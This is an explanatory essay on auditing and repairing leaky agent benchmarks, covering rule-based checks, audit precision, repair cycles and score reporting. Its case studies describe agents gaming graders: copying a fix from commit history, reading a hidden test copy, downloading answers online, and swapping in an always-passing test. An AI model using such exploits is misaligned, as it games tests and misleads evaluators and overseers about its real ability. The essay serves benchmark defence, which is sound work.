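Some evidence supports applying fixed rules before asking a model to judge anything. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* rejected 65 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 104 of 180 on Terminal-Bench. Its two rule-based checks, regrading the saved work and repeating the run, together accounted for 77% of the rejections on the first benchmark and 87% on the second. But repeating every task five times is expensive. Also, 68 of the 104 rejected Terminal-Bench passes had results that changed between runs, and an unstable pass may still be legitimate, so these figures don't show how many leaks the rules would find.

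### A benchmark of 200 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, of which 20 are leaky. The control runs and trivial policies catch ten of the leaky tasks without any false alarms, leaving ten leaky tasks and 180 sound ones. A small model then passes six of the leaky tasks and 27 of the sound ones. If each pass counts as a flag, only six of the 33 flagged tasks, or 18%, are leaky.

The share is low because the controls had already caught the obvious leaks, leaving 18 sound tasks for every leaky one. If the ten leaks they caught had still been in the set and the model had passed six of them, 12 of its 39 flags (31%) would have been leaks.

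If the maintainer flags only the tasks rated hard, three of the six flagged tasks have leaky graders (50%). The next table shows how much reading time this saves and how many leaks it misses, assuming that reading takes 20 minutes a task and the reader recognises every leak.

| What the maintainer reads | Tasks | Time | Leaks found | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 hours | 0 | 10 |
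| Flags on tasks rated hard | 6 | 2 hours | 3 | 7 |
| All flags | 33 | 11 hours | 6 | 4 |
| All remaining tasks | 190 | 63 hours | 10 | 0 |

Finding a leak takes, on average, 40 minutes of reading among the six hard tasks, three hours among the other 27 flags, and about 13 hours among the 157 tasks that the small model failed.

When to stop reading depends on what the benchmark is for. Seven missed leaks can inflate a score by at most 3.5 percentage points, and four by at most two. If the agents being compared are 15 points apart, two hours of reading is probably enough. If the grader will supply rewards for training, 11 hours is worth spending, since a model could learn to use any leak that remains.

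Reading a random sample of the unflagged tasks gives a rough estimate of how many leaks are left. A sample of 30 from the 157 takes ten hours to read and has a 58% chance of including at least one of the four leaks. Even if the sample included none, the 157 tasks could plausibly contain as many as 13 leaks.

A language model can do a first reading of the rest for much less. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five models check the instructions, reference solutions, graders and environments of 50 complex biology tasks for under $15. At that rate, all 200 tasks would cost about $60. An expert still has to check the models' findings, and the cost of that depends mainly on how many are wrong.

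### How flags fare under review

Buchanan and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of how well an audit's flags match the repairs maintainers make. They audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the maintainers repaired 28 of them for version 2.1. Of the tasks the audit system flagged, 57.1% were repaired (precision), and it flagged 71.4% of the repaired tasks (recall). These percentages are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were repaired. A random selection of 35 tasks would have included about 11 of the 28.

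Besides pass rates and run lengths, the system used the task files, saved trajectories and runs of the reference solution, and was designed to use reports from the benchmark's users. A maintainer with only run statistics should probably expect worse results. The measure is also retrospective. The system had helped to find the faults on the final list, so Buchanan and colleagues describe the figures as agreement with the release, not as a test of independent discovery.

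Most of these faults were not leaks either. The most common was a mismatch between the instruction and the grader. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50% once the graders accepted valid work. At least one task did have a leak, because a broken build had left its grader without a correct answer to compare against. The task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

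Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, avoided some of the circularity by comparing their system's findings with 21 issues that the Terminal-Bench maintainers had fixed without seeing those findings. The system found 14 of the 21 issues (66.7%), and 14 of its 24 findings (58.3%) matched one of them. Some of the other ten may have been real faults that the maintainers had not fixed. The results are close to those of Buchanan and colleagues, but both audits cover the same benchmark and many of the same repairs, so they are not independent evidence.

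A third test covered 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of hard tasks from 29 benchmarks. The reviewers read every task, whether or not the system had flagged it. They confirmed 12 of the system's 14 flags (86%) and found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent verdicts.

These error rates are too high to let a script delete or rewrite tasks by itself. Buchanan and colleagues' system can draft a repair, but only a maintainer can accept it.

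### Repairing a leak

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks using the following cycle:

1. Find the route that the agent took to the pass.
2. Make the smallest change that blocks it.
3. Rebuild the task and replay the old run.
4. Confirm that the reference solution still passes.
5. Give agents fresh attempts.
6. Judge any new passes by the same standard as the original one.

In one case study from SWE-Bench Pro, an agent had copied the official fix from the code's commit history. The task's settings also named the commit containing the fix, but the harness never used that field, so deleting it would have looked like a repair without closing the leak. Removing the fix from the history inside the container worked. The agent's recorded command then failed, and fresh attempts produced honest passes.

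Another SWE-Bench Pro task shows why a replay isn't enough. The first repair blocked the command that had displayed the protected material, so the replay failed as intended. But the container also held a readable copy of the hidden test, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. The replay couldn't reveal this because it only repeated the old commands. After the researchers deleted the copy, none of the next attempts reached the material, and one passed legitimately.

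Those last attempts were few. If agents found a remaining copy one time in seven, a maintainer would need 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the tested agents did not reach the material in the attempts they had.

The third case was a task from Agents' Last Exam about reconstructing a robot. Three models had downloaded the same description of the robot from different websites. Blocking one website would have left the others available, so the researchers cut off all outside network access. Only one of nine new attempts then passed, and it did so without cheating. The task was still solvable, but much harder than it had seemed from the earlier results.

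A passing reference solution doesn't show whether an agent can find an answer without the leak. If no new attempt passes, Luo and colleagues consider the leak fixed but the task not yet ready for reuse.

It also helps to try to cheat the repaired grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% by replacing them with a test that always passes, without needing the password.

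If a grader accepts wrong work, the maintainer can usually fix it with a stricter test, then regrade the old submission instead of replaying the run. The instruction has to support the new test. On one Terminal-Bench task, the grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but this rule was not in the instruction. The maintainers kept the test and added the rule to the instruction.

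Bercovich also warns that a fix can make a task impossible, and that fixing a bug sometimes makes a very hard task very easy. In the second case, the bug may have caused most of the difficulty. Buchanan and colleagues recommend recording the change in difficulty instead of adjusting the task until its old pass rate returns.

### Repair, removal or a label

Repairing a task is usually best when the leak is clear and the task is worth keeping. According to Bercovich, some of the best Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours, so closing a leak can take much less time than writing a replacement.

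Some tasks are better dropped than repaired. For the final version of Harbor-Index, at least two senior reviewers examined each of 100 candidate tasks and repaired the broken ones. They dropped those that were still broken or had become too easy, which left 82. Easy tasks didn't belong because the collection was meant to be small and hard. When the evidence is incomplete, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend labeling the case "unresolved" so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for a verdict.

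The worst policy would be to delete every task the small model passed. In the 200-task example, this would remove six leaks and 27 sound tasks, most of them easy. Suppose the maintainer has dealt with all the leaks and is deciding whether to delete those 27 tasks. The table compares two agents on the 180 sound tasks.

| Agent | Passes on the 27 tasks | Passes on the other 153 | Score on all 180 | Score after deletion |
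|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 60 | 48.3% | 39.2% |
| B | 18 | 66 | 46.7% | 43.1% |

Agent A leads before the deletion and agent B leads after it, although neither has changed and every deleted task was sound. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, explain this by writing an agent's score on n tasks as

score = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the difficulty of task i and s(z) is the agent's expected result on tasks of that difficulty. A benchmark therefore weights each level of difficulty by the number of tasks it has there, and deleting easy tasks shifts the weight towards hard ones.

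They also prove that deleting tasks can change one agent's lead over another by at most the average distance that the weight moves along the difficulty scale, multiplied by the fastest rate at which that lead varies with difficulty. A large lead will therefore survive the loss of a few easy tasks, but a narrow one may not. Deletion can also leave a gap in the scale, and progress only within that gap would not affect the score.

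A maintainer who only wants to rank agents cheaply has a reasonable case for deleting easy tasks, because tasks that every agent passes contribute nothing to a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that sets of the easiest tasks ranked agents surprisingly well, but mainly because they often overlapped with the tasks of middling difficulty. On a programming benchmark where the two sets shared only 14% of tasks, the middling tasks gave a better ranking, with a rank correlation 0.078 higher.

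Easy tasks have other uses, though. A developer may want to know whether a new agent has become worse at simple work, and a maintainer needs legitimate passes by weak agents to estimate how often such agents pass and how long their runs usually take. Labeling these tasks keeps them available. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest reporting results separately for each quarter of the difficulty range, which would show that agent A's lead comes entirely from the easy tasks.

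The maintainer should leave a task with a known leak out of the overall score until it is repaired, because its passes inflate that score even if the task is labelled. After the repair, the maintainer should rescore the older agents on the same set of tasks. Removing faulty tasks can also raise scores, if agents were losing credit because of the faults. Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks their audit flagged raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings.

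### What to publish

At a minimum, a maintainer should publish the benchmark's do-nothing score, the small model's per-task results and the lengths of the passing runs. Totals alone leave out most of the evidence. In the example, the small model passes 33 of the 190 remaining tasks, or 17%, which looks unremarkable for a weak agent. Only the per-task results show that six of those passes are on tasks rated hard.

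A maintainer should report the small model's exact version, the harness and the verdict of every run, so that others can judge how weak the agent was. The maintainer should also report the number of output tokens in each passing run, whether that count includes hidden reasoning, and whether the run hit a limit. An average would hide the very short passes that a reader might want to check.

Readers also need to know what the maintainer found and did. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to describe known faults, estimate their effect on scores and explain how to interpret the results. Eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Luo and colleagues propose publishing, next to the score, the share of passes that were unearned. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports its audit findings beside the recorded score and never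 overwrites it, so anyone who disagrees with the audit can still use the original result.

Repairs make scores from different dates hard to compare, so Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of every change. It is safer to publish the number of affected tasks before a leak is fixed and explain how the leak works only afterward, since a detailed description would also help an agent exploit it.
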